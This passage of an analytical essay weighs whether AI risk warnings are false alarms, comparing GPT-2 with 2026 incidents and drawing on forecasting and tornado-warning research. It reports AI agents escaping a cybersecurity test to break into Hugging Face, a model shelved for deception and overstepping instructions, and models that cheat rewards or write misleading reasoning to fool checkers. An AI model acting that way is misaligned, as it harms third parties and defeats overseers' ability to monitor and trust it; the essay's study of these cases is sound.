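Many specialists rejected the word "rogue". "Was this really running amok? No," the visiting professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blamed the company for neglecting basic engineering that would have prevented the incident. She argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of rogue machines benefits OpenAI by excusing the company and making its products look powerful. Higgins also says that OpenAI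 had not restricted the agents properly and that they followed a logical route to an outside server.

Others thought the logic of the route was exactly what should worry people. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos explains that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their developers train them not to. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching a catastrophically dangerous level.

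These views are more compatible than they sound, and the incident was probably a small, avoidable loss of control. Loss of control doesn't require malice or rebellion. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, so the conduct was in an important sense the models' own. But if Khlaaf is right, ordinary precautions would have stopped them, so the incident doesn't prove that control was impossible.

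### Can GPT-2 cast doubt on a rogue agent?

That July the computer scientist John Thickstun published an article that used GPT-2 to urge scepticism about a reported rogue agent. This stretches the precedent further than Marcus's comparison of GPT-2 with Mythos. Marcus compares two decisions to withhold a model because people might misuse it, while Thickstun applies a 2019 warning about misuse to a report about what an AI system did by itself.

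In 2019 OpenAI attracted a great deal of attention by describing its own model, GPT-2, as dangerous, and headlines left out details that would have calmed readers. Both things could easily happen again with a report of a rogue agent, so there is good reason to ask what instructions the agent had, how well the developer had secured the test, and whether anyone outside the company can confirm the story. In the Hugging Face case, the answers made the incident look less like a rebellion and more like a badly run experiment.

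But GPT-2's nine quiet months in 2019 have no bearing on whether the break-in took place. OpenAI's 2019 warning was about what people might do in future, and they mostly didn't do it. Its July 2026 statement was about something that had already happened, and the victim, Hugging Face, can confirm it. Hugging Face had noticed an intruder the week before the statement and already suspected an AI agent acting on its own.

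The causes are different too. A wave of machine-written spam failed to appear in 2019 because spammers had poor tools, cheaper alternatives, or little interest. Whether an agent stays within its limits during a test depends instead on how its developer trained it and how well the developer contained it.

A sceptic could still question OpenAI's credibility. If it exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, it may have exaggerated again. That suspicion is reasonable but weak seven years later, by which time at least four of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement had left the company. OpenAI was also admitting that its product broke into another firm, which reflects badly on the company even if it makes the product look capable. A sceptic would do better to cite Khlaaf, who discusses the actual test, than GPT-2.

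### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In August OpenAI separated the two kinds of danger more clearly than it had in 2019. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident, which involved models acting on their own, as one sign of growing risk. It "separately" cites early evidence that a coming model called Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking, a danger that lay mostly in what attackers might do with such a model.

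OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra. So far this resembles what happened with Mythos and Fable, where the developer found a dangerous skill and added safeguards before selling the model widely.

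OpenAI had planned to bring the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI dropped the plan because of the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) describes a more worrying combination, in which the model was both more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its instructions.

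Such a model can cause trouble even if nobody misuses it. An honest customer might give it an ordinary task and find that it had done something they never asked for, then misled them about it. The defence that OpenAI was only worried about bad people is accurate for GPT-2 but false for GPT-6.1 Astra.

Jackson expected some people to call the announcement a stunt to excite investors, and he conceded that AI executives' exaggerations have helped make their products seem powerful. But the announcement seemed oddly timed for marketing. There were signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, some users were promising to move to Anthropic, and OpenAI had to announce the decision on the eve of its annual developer event.

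His real objection is that OpenAI should not be the one to decide. The company ran the tests and judged the results, so everyone else has to take its word that the model was bad enough to hold back, as they would have if it had called the model safe. There is some outside evidence about the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which might make its conduct less alarming. Robert Kirk, who leads this work at the institute, remained concerned because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked even targets it had described as real.

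OpenAI planned to keep building on the same underlying model while it worked on the faults. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Releasing a successor does not show that the earlier version was fine, though critics may see the old pattern of alarm, delay and release within seven weeks. To show that the September decision was a false alarm, they would need evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved well. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could provide that, because the company never released the model.

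### Models that staff would rather not release

By late November the worry extended to models not yet publicly named. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told her that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

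They gave two reasons. First, developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks, and more capable models are better at earning those rewards by cheating. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes leave that reasoning out or write a misleading version that would satisfy whoever is checking. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", at which point many existing safety methods would stop working.

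Most of Mills's sources are anonymous, outsiders can't examine the models, and a company's reputation benefits from the claim that it has an astonishing unreleased model. However, several of the same people told her that their executives had lost touch with the risks and might put profit before safety, which would hurt the companies' reputations. The claims about ability also don't rest on anonymous sources alone. An Anthropic mathematician, working with an unreleased version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

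Withholding a model is a much weaker remedy here than it was in 2019. A developer can keep a model from a spammer by not releasing it, but if the danger is the model's own conduct, it is just as dangerous when staff run it inside the company, and perhaps more so, because they may give it more freedom there. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released to anyone. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI told her that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

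Calling the models "too unsafe to release" is therefore misleading in one way. The worry is about controlling the models, but the phrase suggests that the danger comes from the public, as with GPT-2, and that keeping the models private would prevent it. The employees who want to stop training seem to have understood their own worry better than those who would only keep future models in-house.

### How far the 2019 defence carries over

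Placed in the grid of causes and sizes, the cases spread out from GPT-2's corner.

| Case | Cause | Size of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Misuse | Limited |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Misuse | Limited to catastrophic |
| Hugging Face break-in (July 2026) | Loss of control, though avoidable | Limited |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Loss of control | Not stated |
| Unreleased models (November 2026) | Loss of control | Not stated; possibly catastrophic or existential |

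Mythos Preview appears in two columns because the harm from hacking can be limited or catastrophic. A thief who empties a company's accounts does limited harm, but an attacker who cuts off power to a large region in winter could kill a great many people. Anthropic mentioned both infrastructure and lives but never estimated how bad an attack might be. Fable 5's restrictions on biology fit the catastrophic column more clearly, since the obvious fear is a pathogen. The entry for the unreleased models is also an inference, because Mills reports no forecast of extinction. It rests on the fact that a system that can deceive its makers and resist containment has some of the abilities that specialists associate with the worst outcomes.

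People who defend the GPT-2 decision usually say that the warning was about misuse and that the misuse was minor, and both are true of GPT-2. The warning about Mythos Preview was also about misuse, but the misuse was not minor. Saying that the warning was only about misuse isn't much of a defence there, because a warning that criminals might disable hospitals is serious enough to damage the reputation of anyone who gives it carelessly. The warning about GPT-6.1 Astra was not about misuse, and OpenAI has not said enough for anybody to judge whether misuse of that model would be minor.

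One part of the 2019 defence holds in every case, because none of these developers predicted that a particular model would cause disaster by a particular date. Listing Mythos or Astra as a failed prophecy of doom is therefore the same mistake as listing GPT-2. Critics can instead ask whether the precaution was reasonable given the evidence, and there is far more evidence to argue about for Mythos Preview than OpenAI offered for GPT-2.

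An AI safety advocate who says that GPT-2 has nothing to do with extinction, because the concern was misuse, cannot then present Mythos's hacking skill as proof that the warnings of extinction were right. Better hacking tools do make some routes to catastrophe easier, and an AI system that escaped control would certainly find them useful. But people carried out the attacks behind the rise that Britain reported in November, so that rise is little evidence of whether a machine would ever decide to break into computers.

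## What an uneventful misuse warning says about a warning of catastrophe

Three of the people who signed the GPT-2 announcement later co-founded Anthropic, and they have since warned of much worse things than spam. Suppose the track-record version of the critics' case is right, so that little of the misuse these three warned of in 2019 happened and readers should trust them somewhat less. That could mean believing their warnings of catastrophe only slightly less or hardly at all, and a small calculation helps show what the size of that reduction should depend on.

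### A worked example

Every number in this example is illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities for OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else.

A hypothetical source of warnings is either an over-warner or well calibrated. An over-warner raises the alarm too easily, and 80% of its misuse warnings come to nothing. A well-calibrated source judges probabilities accurately and warns about misuse harms that are as likely as not, so 50% of its misuse warnings come to nothing. You have no idea which type the source is, so you give each a 50% chance.

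The source then warns about misuse, and nothing much happens. Of 100 such sources, 50 would be over-warners, and 40 of those would have given an uneventful warning. The other 50 would be well calibrated, and 25 of those would have given one too. So 40 of the 65 sources with an uneventful warning are over-warners, and the chance that this source is one has risen from 50% to about 62%.

Now suppose the same source warns of a catastrophe, and the warning implies a 10% risk if the source is well calibrated and a 1% risk if it over-warns. Before the uneventful misuse warning, you would have given the two figures equal weight and estimated the risk at 5.5%. Afterwards you would give the 1% figure more weight, and your estimate would fall to about 4.5%.

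This calculation treats exaggerating about spam and exaggerating about catastrophe as the same tendency. They may be partly separate, just as a doctor can be too pessimistic about back problems but accurate about heart problems. If only half of the shift carries over, the chance that the person giving the warning exaggerates rises to about 56%, and the estimate falls to about 5.0%.

| What you have seen | Chance of an over-warner | Estimated risk of catastrophe |
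|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 5.5% |
| One uneventful misuse warning, half carried over | 56% | 5.0% |
| One uneventful misuse warning, fully carried over | 62% | 4.5% |
| Five uneventful misuse warnings, fully carried over | 91% | 1.8% |
| One misuse warning that came true, fully carried over | 29% | 7.4% |

With these numbers, one quiet episode justifies a modest discount. Few precautions are worth taking against a 5.5% risk of catastrophe but not against a 4.5% risk. Five quiet episodes would justify a large discount, provided they were independent of one another. A critic who wants to dismiss warnings of catastrophe therefore needs a long list of false alarms, which has proved hard to compile for any one group of people. In this example, a warning that came true would cancel out nearly two that didn't.

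As with Scott Alexander's two theories about Putin, how much an uneventful warning should lower the estimate depends heavily on how confident the warning was. If a well-calibrated source gives only tentative warnings, and 75% of them come to nothing, then one uneventful warning is weak evidence that a source over-warns, and the estimate falls only to 5.4%. If a well-calibrated source's warnings would come true 80% of the time, one failure lowers the estimate to 2.8%. OpenAI's 2019 warning sounds much more like the tentative kind.

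The example also assumes that you have only the source's word to go on. If you can examine the argument for expecting a catastrophe, or repeat the tests behind it, you have less reason to care who first made the argument.

### What Jack Clark thinks OpenAI got wrong

Jack Clark assessed the GPT-2 warning five years later in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). In 2019 OpenAI's researchers were studying how models improve as they get larger, and he recalls that when they looked at GPT-2 they also saw all the bigger models that would follow. He wrote of the malicious uses that "everything we listed here happened", but mostly much later and with much better systems. In his view, "the internet still has integrity", and the harms were further off than OpenAI had thought and, so far, less significant.

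He attributes the mistake partly to OpenAI's staff asking what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology. Very few organisations are as skilled and well funded as a leading AI laboratory, and he doubts that even intelligence agencies have many such teams. Most people who might misuse a text generator won't set one up from published code. Misuse grew once anyone could type a request into a simple chat window, just as abuse of fake images had grown once easy-to-use websites let people make them.

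OpenAI also missed what Clark considers probably the most disruptive use of language models, which is filling the web with low-grade writing to make money. People can do this without wishing anyone harm, so it did not appear on a list of malicious uses.

Clark regrets that OpenAI ran too few experiments. It had tested how readers responded to synthetic news articles, which he thinks helped the discussion, but it had no similar evidence for its warning about impersonation. He also suspects that the slow release backfired by provoking people to build their own versions and prove OpenAI wrong. That explanation fits Connor Leahy. Clark lists Grover among his examples too, but it fits less well because Grover's makers had their own reason to build a generator.

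Withholding could not have worked for long in any case. Clark roughly estimated that training GPT-2 cost between $50,000 and $100,000 in 2019 and between $250 and $500 in 2024. He concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years.

Financial trading taught him that timing is hard to get right, and he thinks the same is true of the scale and severity of harms. That makes forecasts a poor basis for strict laws. By 2024 he had come to disagree with proposals to license AI developers or halt development worldwide, partly because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still supported one idea from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor what AI can do and how it affects society. He also asked whether people making confident claims about the models of 2024, including himself, were repeating the mistakes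 of 2019.

Clark's review is more candid than most forecasters' reviews of themselves, and parts of it support the critics. He says that OpenAI saw the harms as imminent, but the announcement never described them that way. If his memory is right, OpenAI was more confident than its cautious wording suggests, and its error should count against it more than a mistaken but tentative warning would. Clark judges himself more leniently when he says that well-founded forecasts come true "at some point", because a forecast without a date can never be proved wrong.

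The two errors he admits to affect a warning of catastrophe differently. Someone who usually predicts dangers too early may still be right that they are coming, so a listener should distrust the dates most. Someone who overestimates severity is a worse guide to catastrophe, because a catastrophe differs from a nuisance only in how severe it is.

### What carries over from spam to catastrophe

The carry-over was simply a number in the worked example, but in practice it depends on whether the same people, methods and incentives are behind both warnings.

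Treating "AI safety advocates" as a single source hides differences in how the GPT-2 warning affects their credibility. Any loss of trust applies most directly to the seven people who signed the announcement. It doesn't apply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction for much longer but did not sign. Buck Shlegeris had expected little direct harm from GPT-2 and was right, so the episode should, if anything, slightly raise trust in him.

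People who have never met can make the same mistake if they reason the same way. In 2019 OpenAI's staff imagined what a capable malicious user could do and inferred that somebody would soon do it. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen could easily make the same mistake by imagining a terrorist with the skills and patience of a trained biologist. Clark's diagnosis is a good reason to be more sceptical of warnings about catastrophic misuse, but it becomes a weaker reason as AI systems do more of the skilled work themselves.

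The lack of notable misuse after GPT-2's release has much less bearing on warnings about loss of control. The danger from an AI system that deceives its developers or escapes from a test doesn't depend on how much effort criminals make or how hard they find the software to use. Arguments about loss of control can fail for other reasons, such as wrongly assuming that behavior seen in artificial tests will persist in ordinary use. The months after GPT-2's release provide almost no evidence about whether they do.

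Forecasters can also improve their methods. Anthropic supported its warning about Mythos with test results and flaws that had been repaired, which is closer to the standard of evidence Clark wished OpenAI had met in 2019. A forecaster's old fault is less reason to doubt its new warnings once it has corrected that fault.

An uneventful misuse warning counts for more against a warning of catastrophe when the same incentive could have inflated both. If OpenAI exaggerated in 2019 because it wanted attention, the same motive could affect any later warning from a company with a model to sell. An academic with nothing to sell would not have that commercial motive, but might still want attention. Exaggeration could also be worse in warnings of distant catastrophe than it was in warnings about spam, because a prediction of extinction by 2050 can't be checked for a long time, while a prediction of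 a wave of spam this year can be checked by December.

One forecasting tournament offers some evidence on whether short-range accuracy is a good guide to whose long-range forecasts to believe. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the short-range questions were known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute's report on those questions, found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, adds that people's accuracy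 on these questions did not correlate with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

The people most worried about extinction were not noticeably worse at short-range forecasting than those least worried, so their record neither discredits their view nor favours it. If forecasting skill carried over strongly to long-range risk, the most accurate forecasters might have been expected to lean towards one view of that risk, and they did not. But the comparison used only 38 questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI.

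### How many false alarms are worth it

So far, false alarms have counted only against the people who raised them. In 2026 Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about risks from AI, argued that this is the wrong way to think about warnings. The boy in the fable lied about the wolf, but people now say someone "cried wolf" even when they voiced an honest and reasonable worry about something that turned out fine.

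Her argument weighs the harm of a wolf attack against the burden of responding to alarms. Suppose an attack harms a village a hundred times as much as turning out for an alarm does, and turning out always saves the flock. If the villagers respond to 99 false alarms and one real one, they break even, because the burden of turning out a hundred times equals the harm they avoid. With any fewer false alarms, they are better off responding. They should therefore respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, which means a sensible lookout will be wrong most of the time.

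Grace says people have asked her whether AI safety advocates cried wolf about an early GPT model. She doesn't know of anyone who did, and thinks she probably told them so. But she considers that answer harmful, because people who rush to deny any false alarm accept that even one would be shameful. Those who see a real danger may then keep quiet until they are certain, fearing that a false alarm would use up the movement's only chance to be believed.

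This is a fair criticism of defenders who merely point out that OpenAI warned only about spam. They could add that the warning might have been worth giving even though the spam never came.

One could object that this excuses endless alarms, since anyone who has been wrong fifty times can say that the danger was always unlikely and that the next warning is still worth taking seriously. Grace acknowledges this problem and proposes collecting many predictions from a person or movement and scoring them together, instead of mocking each danger that fails to appear. If someone gives each of fifty events a 10% chance, about five should happen, and if none do, that person is exaggerating the risk.

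Her proposal would work well for forecasts of things like spam, fraud and hacking, as long as the forecasters state probabilities, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose that one theory gives each new model a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another gives it a 0.1% chance. After a hundred uneventful models, the second theory fits the record only about two and a half times as well as the first, which is too little evidence to be worth the wait. Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true, either. Scorers would have to rely on predictions of earlier steps, such as how often models disobey instructions in tests, and hope that people who are good at these are also good at forecasting extinction.

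The argument also depends on how much harm comes from acting on the alarm. Withholding GPT-2 for nine months did fairly little harm, even if the delay hampered some researchers. Stopping AI development worldwide for years would do enormous harm if AI would otherwise have cured diseases in that time, and Clark adds the danger of giving governments powers they would not return. But if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, the same arithmetic appears to justify any number of alarms and almost any harm from acting on them. Grace's ratio is most useful for precautions that do little harm and guard against large but finite losses.

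### What false alarms do to the people who hear them

Grace's village also needs people who still respond to the hundredth alarm. Most research on whether people keep responding after false alarms concerns weather warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado appears in the place and period the forecasters named.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used a regression to compare tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 while holding other factors constant. They estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average). They also estimated that a national fall in this share over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to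 11%.

These large effects complicate Grace's arithmetic. If a false alarm makes people less likely to shelter next time, the resulting deaths count against it. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, could not have reduced casualties by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms. For tornadoes, the best ratio of false alarms to real ones was evidently far below 99 to 1.

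Their data covered casualties but not what people did when they heard a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done, within about a month of one of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. Each additional percentage point reduced the odds by about 2%.

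Most of these people hadn't noticed the false alarms. Almost 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. They also disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable warning that happened not to come true, 35% described one issued without good cause, and a few spoke of lies. People arguing about GPT-2 disagree in the same way. However, neither the frequency people perceived nor the definition they chose predicted whether they took protective action, and only 11% of the households in the sample took part in the survey.

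A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and matched their answers to local records. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people took protective action. People who *believed* that false alarms were common were more likely to act. The region may have been a poor place to look for an effect, because the average county false-alarm ratio was already about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. The evidence from tornadoes is therefore too mixed to establish the "cry wolf effect" as a general law of human behaviour.

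An experiment can separate causes more cleanly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Each player made 60 decisions. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Jared LeClerc's doctoral thesis describes the set-up in more detail. The choice has the same structure as the one in Grace's village, but the ratio of the loss to the price of the precaution is five to one instead of a hundred to one.

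A computer advised most of the players to use salt whenever the chance of frost reached a threshold, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% depending on the player. The share of warnings that proved false ranged from 68% at the 10% threshold to 53% at the 40% threshold. Even at 20%, the best possible setting, 64% were false. Some players also saw the probability of frost, while the rest saw only the temperature forecast and the advice. The analysis covered 354 students.

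Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, because the most cautious adviser wasted the players' money and the least cautious one missed too many frosts. But reducing false alarms slightly, from 64% to 60%, made no significant difference to how well players decided or how closely they followed the advice. Telling them the probability did help. LeClerc (2014) reports in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* that, at the 20% setting, the average expected cost of a decision fell from about $1,050 to $991 when players saw the probability, and they followed the advice more closely. Their trust in the forecasts also seemed to rise, from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, but that could have been chance.

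The most useful lesson for AI developers may be that they gain little by warning slightly less often and could gain more by stating a probability, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-2.

Several things about these studies don't transfer to AI. Tornado and frost warnings come often, from one familiar source and about one familiar danger, and everyone soon learns whether they were right. Warnings about AI models are few, come from rival companies and campaigners, and often end in an argument about whether anything happened. Sheltering from a tornado is a quick personal decision, while slowing AI development requires governments and companies to act together. Students making hypothetical decisions about salting roads are even less like a government deciding whether to regulate a laboratory.

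More importantly, all these studies measure how people respond to warnings, not whether the next warning is true. Past false alarms in a county don't make the next tornado any weaker. The studies therefore bear on the worry that people will stop listening to advocates, not on how much trust the advocates deserve. Each study also looked at false alarms and later warnings about the same danger. None tested whether people who have heard too many false tornado warnings will also ignore a warning about an epidemic, which would be closer to the move from warnings about spam to warnings about extinction.

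### Whether people keep the two dangers apart

If people think about the everyday harms of AI separately from the existential ones, a false alarm about fake news should do limited damage to the credibility of warnings about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide some of the best evidence on this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, although they were investigating a different worry. Many critics, including Gary Marcus, say that talk of extinction distracts the public from more immediate harms such as misinformation.

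Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Another group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing or how likely various outcomes were. In the later experiments, they also rated how serious the outcomes would be.

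The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

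Hoes and Gilardi also used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to rise and fall together. Worries about existential risk formed one group and worries about immediate risks another. So ordinary people do seem to distinguish the kind of harm OpenAI named in 2019 from the end of humanity, at least when a survey lists them separately, which newspaper headlines about a "dangerous" AI don't do.

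People don't fully separate the two kinds of danger. In the first experiment, reading about extinction also raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, nearly two-thirds of the increase for existential risk. The third experiment found a smaller increase of 0.12 points, which was no longer significant after correction. If worrying more about one danger can make people worry more about the other, doubting one might also make them doubt the other.

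Hoes and Gilardi did not test that. Their participants read a few headlines in one sitting, and nobody told them that an earlier warning had not come true or that the same people had issued both warnings. To find out how GPT-2 affected the credibility of later warnings, a researcher would have to tell some participants about a company whose fears of fake news proved exaggerated, then show everyone a warning of catastrophe attributed to either that company or a stranger. The difference in belief between those two cases would directly measure how much the source's identity matters.

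## How much of the goalpost-shifting charge depends on the confusion

A withheld model that proves harmless may show that someone raised a false alarm. It shows that someone shifted the goalposts only if they had named the model's release as a condition for alarm and later replaced that condition. OpenAI did neither with GPT-2.

For GPT-2 to count as a case of goalpost-shifting, an advocate would have had to predict, say in January 2019, that the first program able to write a believable news article would wreck society, and then claim a year later that the real danger was a program that could write software. OpenAI did warn about future models in November 2019, but it had already done so in February, so it was not replacing a failed prediction.

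The 2019 warnings about GPT-2 concerned spam, and the 2026 warnings about Claude Mythos concerned hacking, which can be dangerous whether or not spam was. GPT-2 is therefore a weaker example of goalpost-shifting than it seems to people who believe OpenAI called it a threat to humanity. On that misreading, GPT-2's safe release proved the warning wrong, and some of the same people then moved the threshold for danger to Mythos.

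Mythos isn't by itself an example of goalpost-shifting either. A critic may think Fable 5's safeguards are poor, but safeguards were the condition Anthropic set in April, and it didn't replace that condition with a different one.

So any critic who uses GPT-2 to argue that the goalposts have shifted is relying on the confusion. We would have to check what critics have written to know how many make that argument.

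### Fourteen statements by eleven critics

The sample below consists of fourteen statements from 2023 to 2026 in which named critics accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf or shifting the goalposts. Some critics make the charge loosely, against any warning they consider baseless or self-serving. Most of the 2026 statements came from web searches for "crying wolf", "GPT-2" and "too dangerous to release", which were more likely to find critics who mention withheld models. The others came from earlier coverage of the dispute, except for one 2023 article, included because its argument doesn't rely on GPT-2. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole debate. The classification covers only the passage in which the critic makes the charge.

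A critic had to mention something like deceptive or abusive text to give the right reason for withholding GPT-2. The Next Web quoted Jack Clark on that concern in 2019. For Mythos, the right reason was hacking.

Only four of the fourteen statements cite a withheld model. Jimmy Wales compared Mythos with a 1995 program for finding security holes, so he evidently knew that the worry was hacking. Ingram, who reported the comparison, added that people who cite the boy who cried wolf nearly always forget that the wolf did come. Ben Thompson also gave the right reason. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, he sympathised with cynics who call Anthropic's statements scare-mongering as marketing, and noted that Fable followed Mythos Preview within two months. But he found Fable so impressive that rival models felt "small and dumb" beside it, which suggests that Anthropic had at least built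 something unusual.

The other two, Gary Marcus and Ben Goertzel, both wrote in June 2026 and are the only critics in the sample who cite GPT-2. Neither gives OpenAI's reason for withholding it. Marcus only applied the phrase "too dangerous to release" to both models. Goertzel recalled OpenAI "agonizing in public" over GPT-2, then assured his readers that neither GPT-2 nor Mythos was a runaway mind that would turn into Skynet, though OpenAI had never suggested that GPT-2 was one. His main point was about marketing: people who finally get a forbidden product feel they are holding something powerful. He admitted that he couldn't say how much of the companies' worry was sincere. But the pattern he describes consists only of GPT-2 and Mythos, so it depends on those two cases.

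None of the four gives a false reason, such as extinction. Where the confusion appears, it comes from leaving the reason out.

Most of the statements from the autumn of 2026 respond to a different event, Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Both were warning of extinction, so critics could attack their claims without citing an old warning about spam.

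Marcus objects in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that nobody has explained with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine with a motive would kill everyone. If he is right, the warning is bad even if no earlier warning failed. He also took Coxon and Hubinger as good evidence that at least some of these companies believe what they say. That seems inconsistent with his complaint three months earlier that Anthropic's founders keep repeating the same publicity tactic, although people can believe a warning and still exploit it.

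The science writer Philip Ball made two different arguments within a month. In September, his *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) argued that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. In October, he wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real objection is to the framing, not the probabilities, because journalists and politicians assume that whoever builds the technology must know best. He added that such warnings are not new, citing Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This point is weaker than the one about deference, because a warning can be old without having failed.

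*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) makes the charge most directly. It says that people in the industry have been calling unimaginable risks imminent for years and that "None of that has come to pass." To show that they called the risks imminent, Jones cites a news report from 30 May 2023 about the one-sentence statement on extinction, but the statement gave no date. His failed forecasts that did have dates were promises rather than warnings. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. Those are fair reasons to distrust technology executives, but executives who promise too much may just as easily play down dangers as exaggerate them. Jones thinks the threat from AI that builds bioweapons or attacks infrastructure is serious, and fears that the hype makes people doubt it.

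Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that the companies' warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (April 2023), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued that fear is useful to the people who spread it, because it makes OpenAI's products look powerful and gives campaigners a living. The article was chosen because it doesn't use GPT-2 as evidence, although GPT-2 would have suited its argument about OpenAI.

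A critic can still conflate the two dangers without mentioning GPT-2, and Weiss-Blatt partly did. She listed frightening remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and put his worries about disinformation and cyberattacks next to his comment that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". But she did distinguish the dangers when Marcus publicly asked whether he counted as a doomer if he feared misinformation but doubted that robots would take over. She answered that he did not.

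Weiss-Blatt returned to the subject at the end of 2024 in *2024*, Techdirt's review of the year, which contains the sample's most detailed case of shifted goalposts. A reader named Drew Wilson made the same charge more bluntly in the comments. He remembered people predicting throughout 2023 that AI would drive humanity extinct in 2024, and he expected them to move the goalposts to 2025 or 2026.

| Statement | Charge | Withheld model cited | Right reason given | Survives without the model |
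|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt in Techdirt, April 2023 | Crying wolf | None | – | Yes |
| Kevin Roose, December 2024 | Crying wolf | None | – | Yes |
| Weiss-Blatt in Techdirt, end of 2024 | Shifting goalposts | None | – | Yes |
| Drew Wilson, comment in Techdirt, end of 2024 | Shifting goalposts | None | – | Yes |
| David Sacks, October 2025 | Crying wolf, for gain | None | – | Yes |
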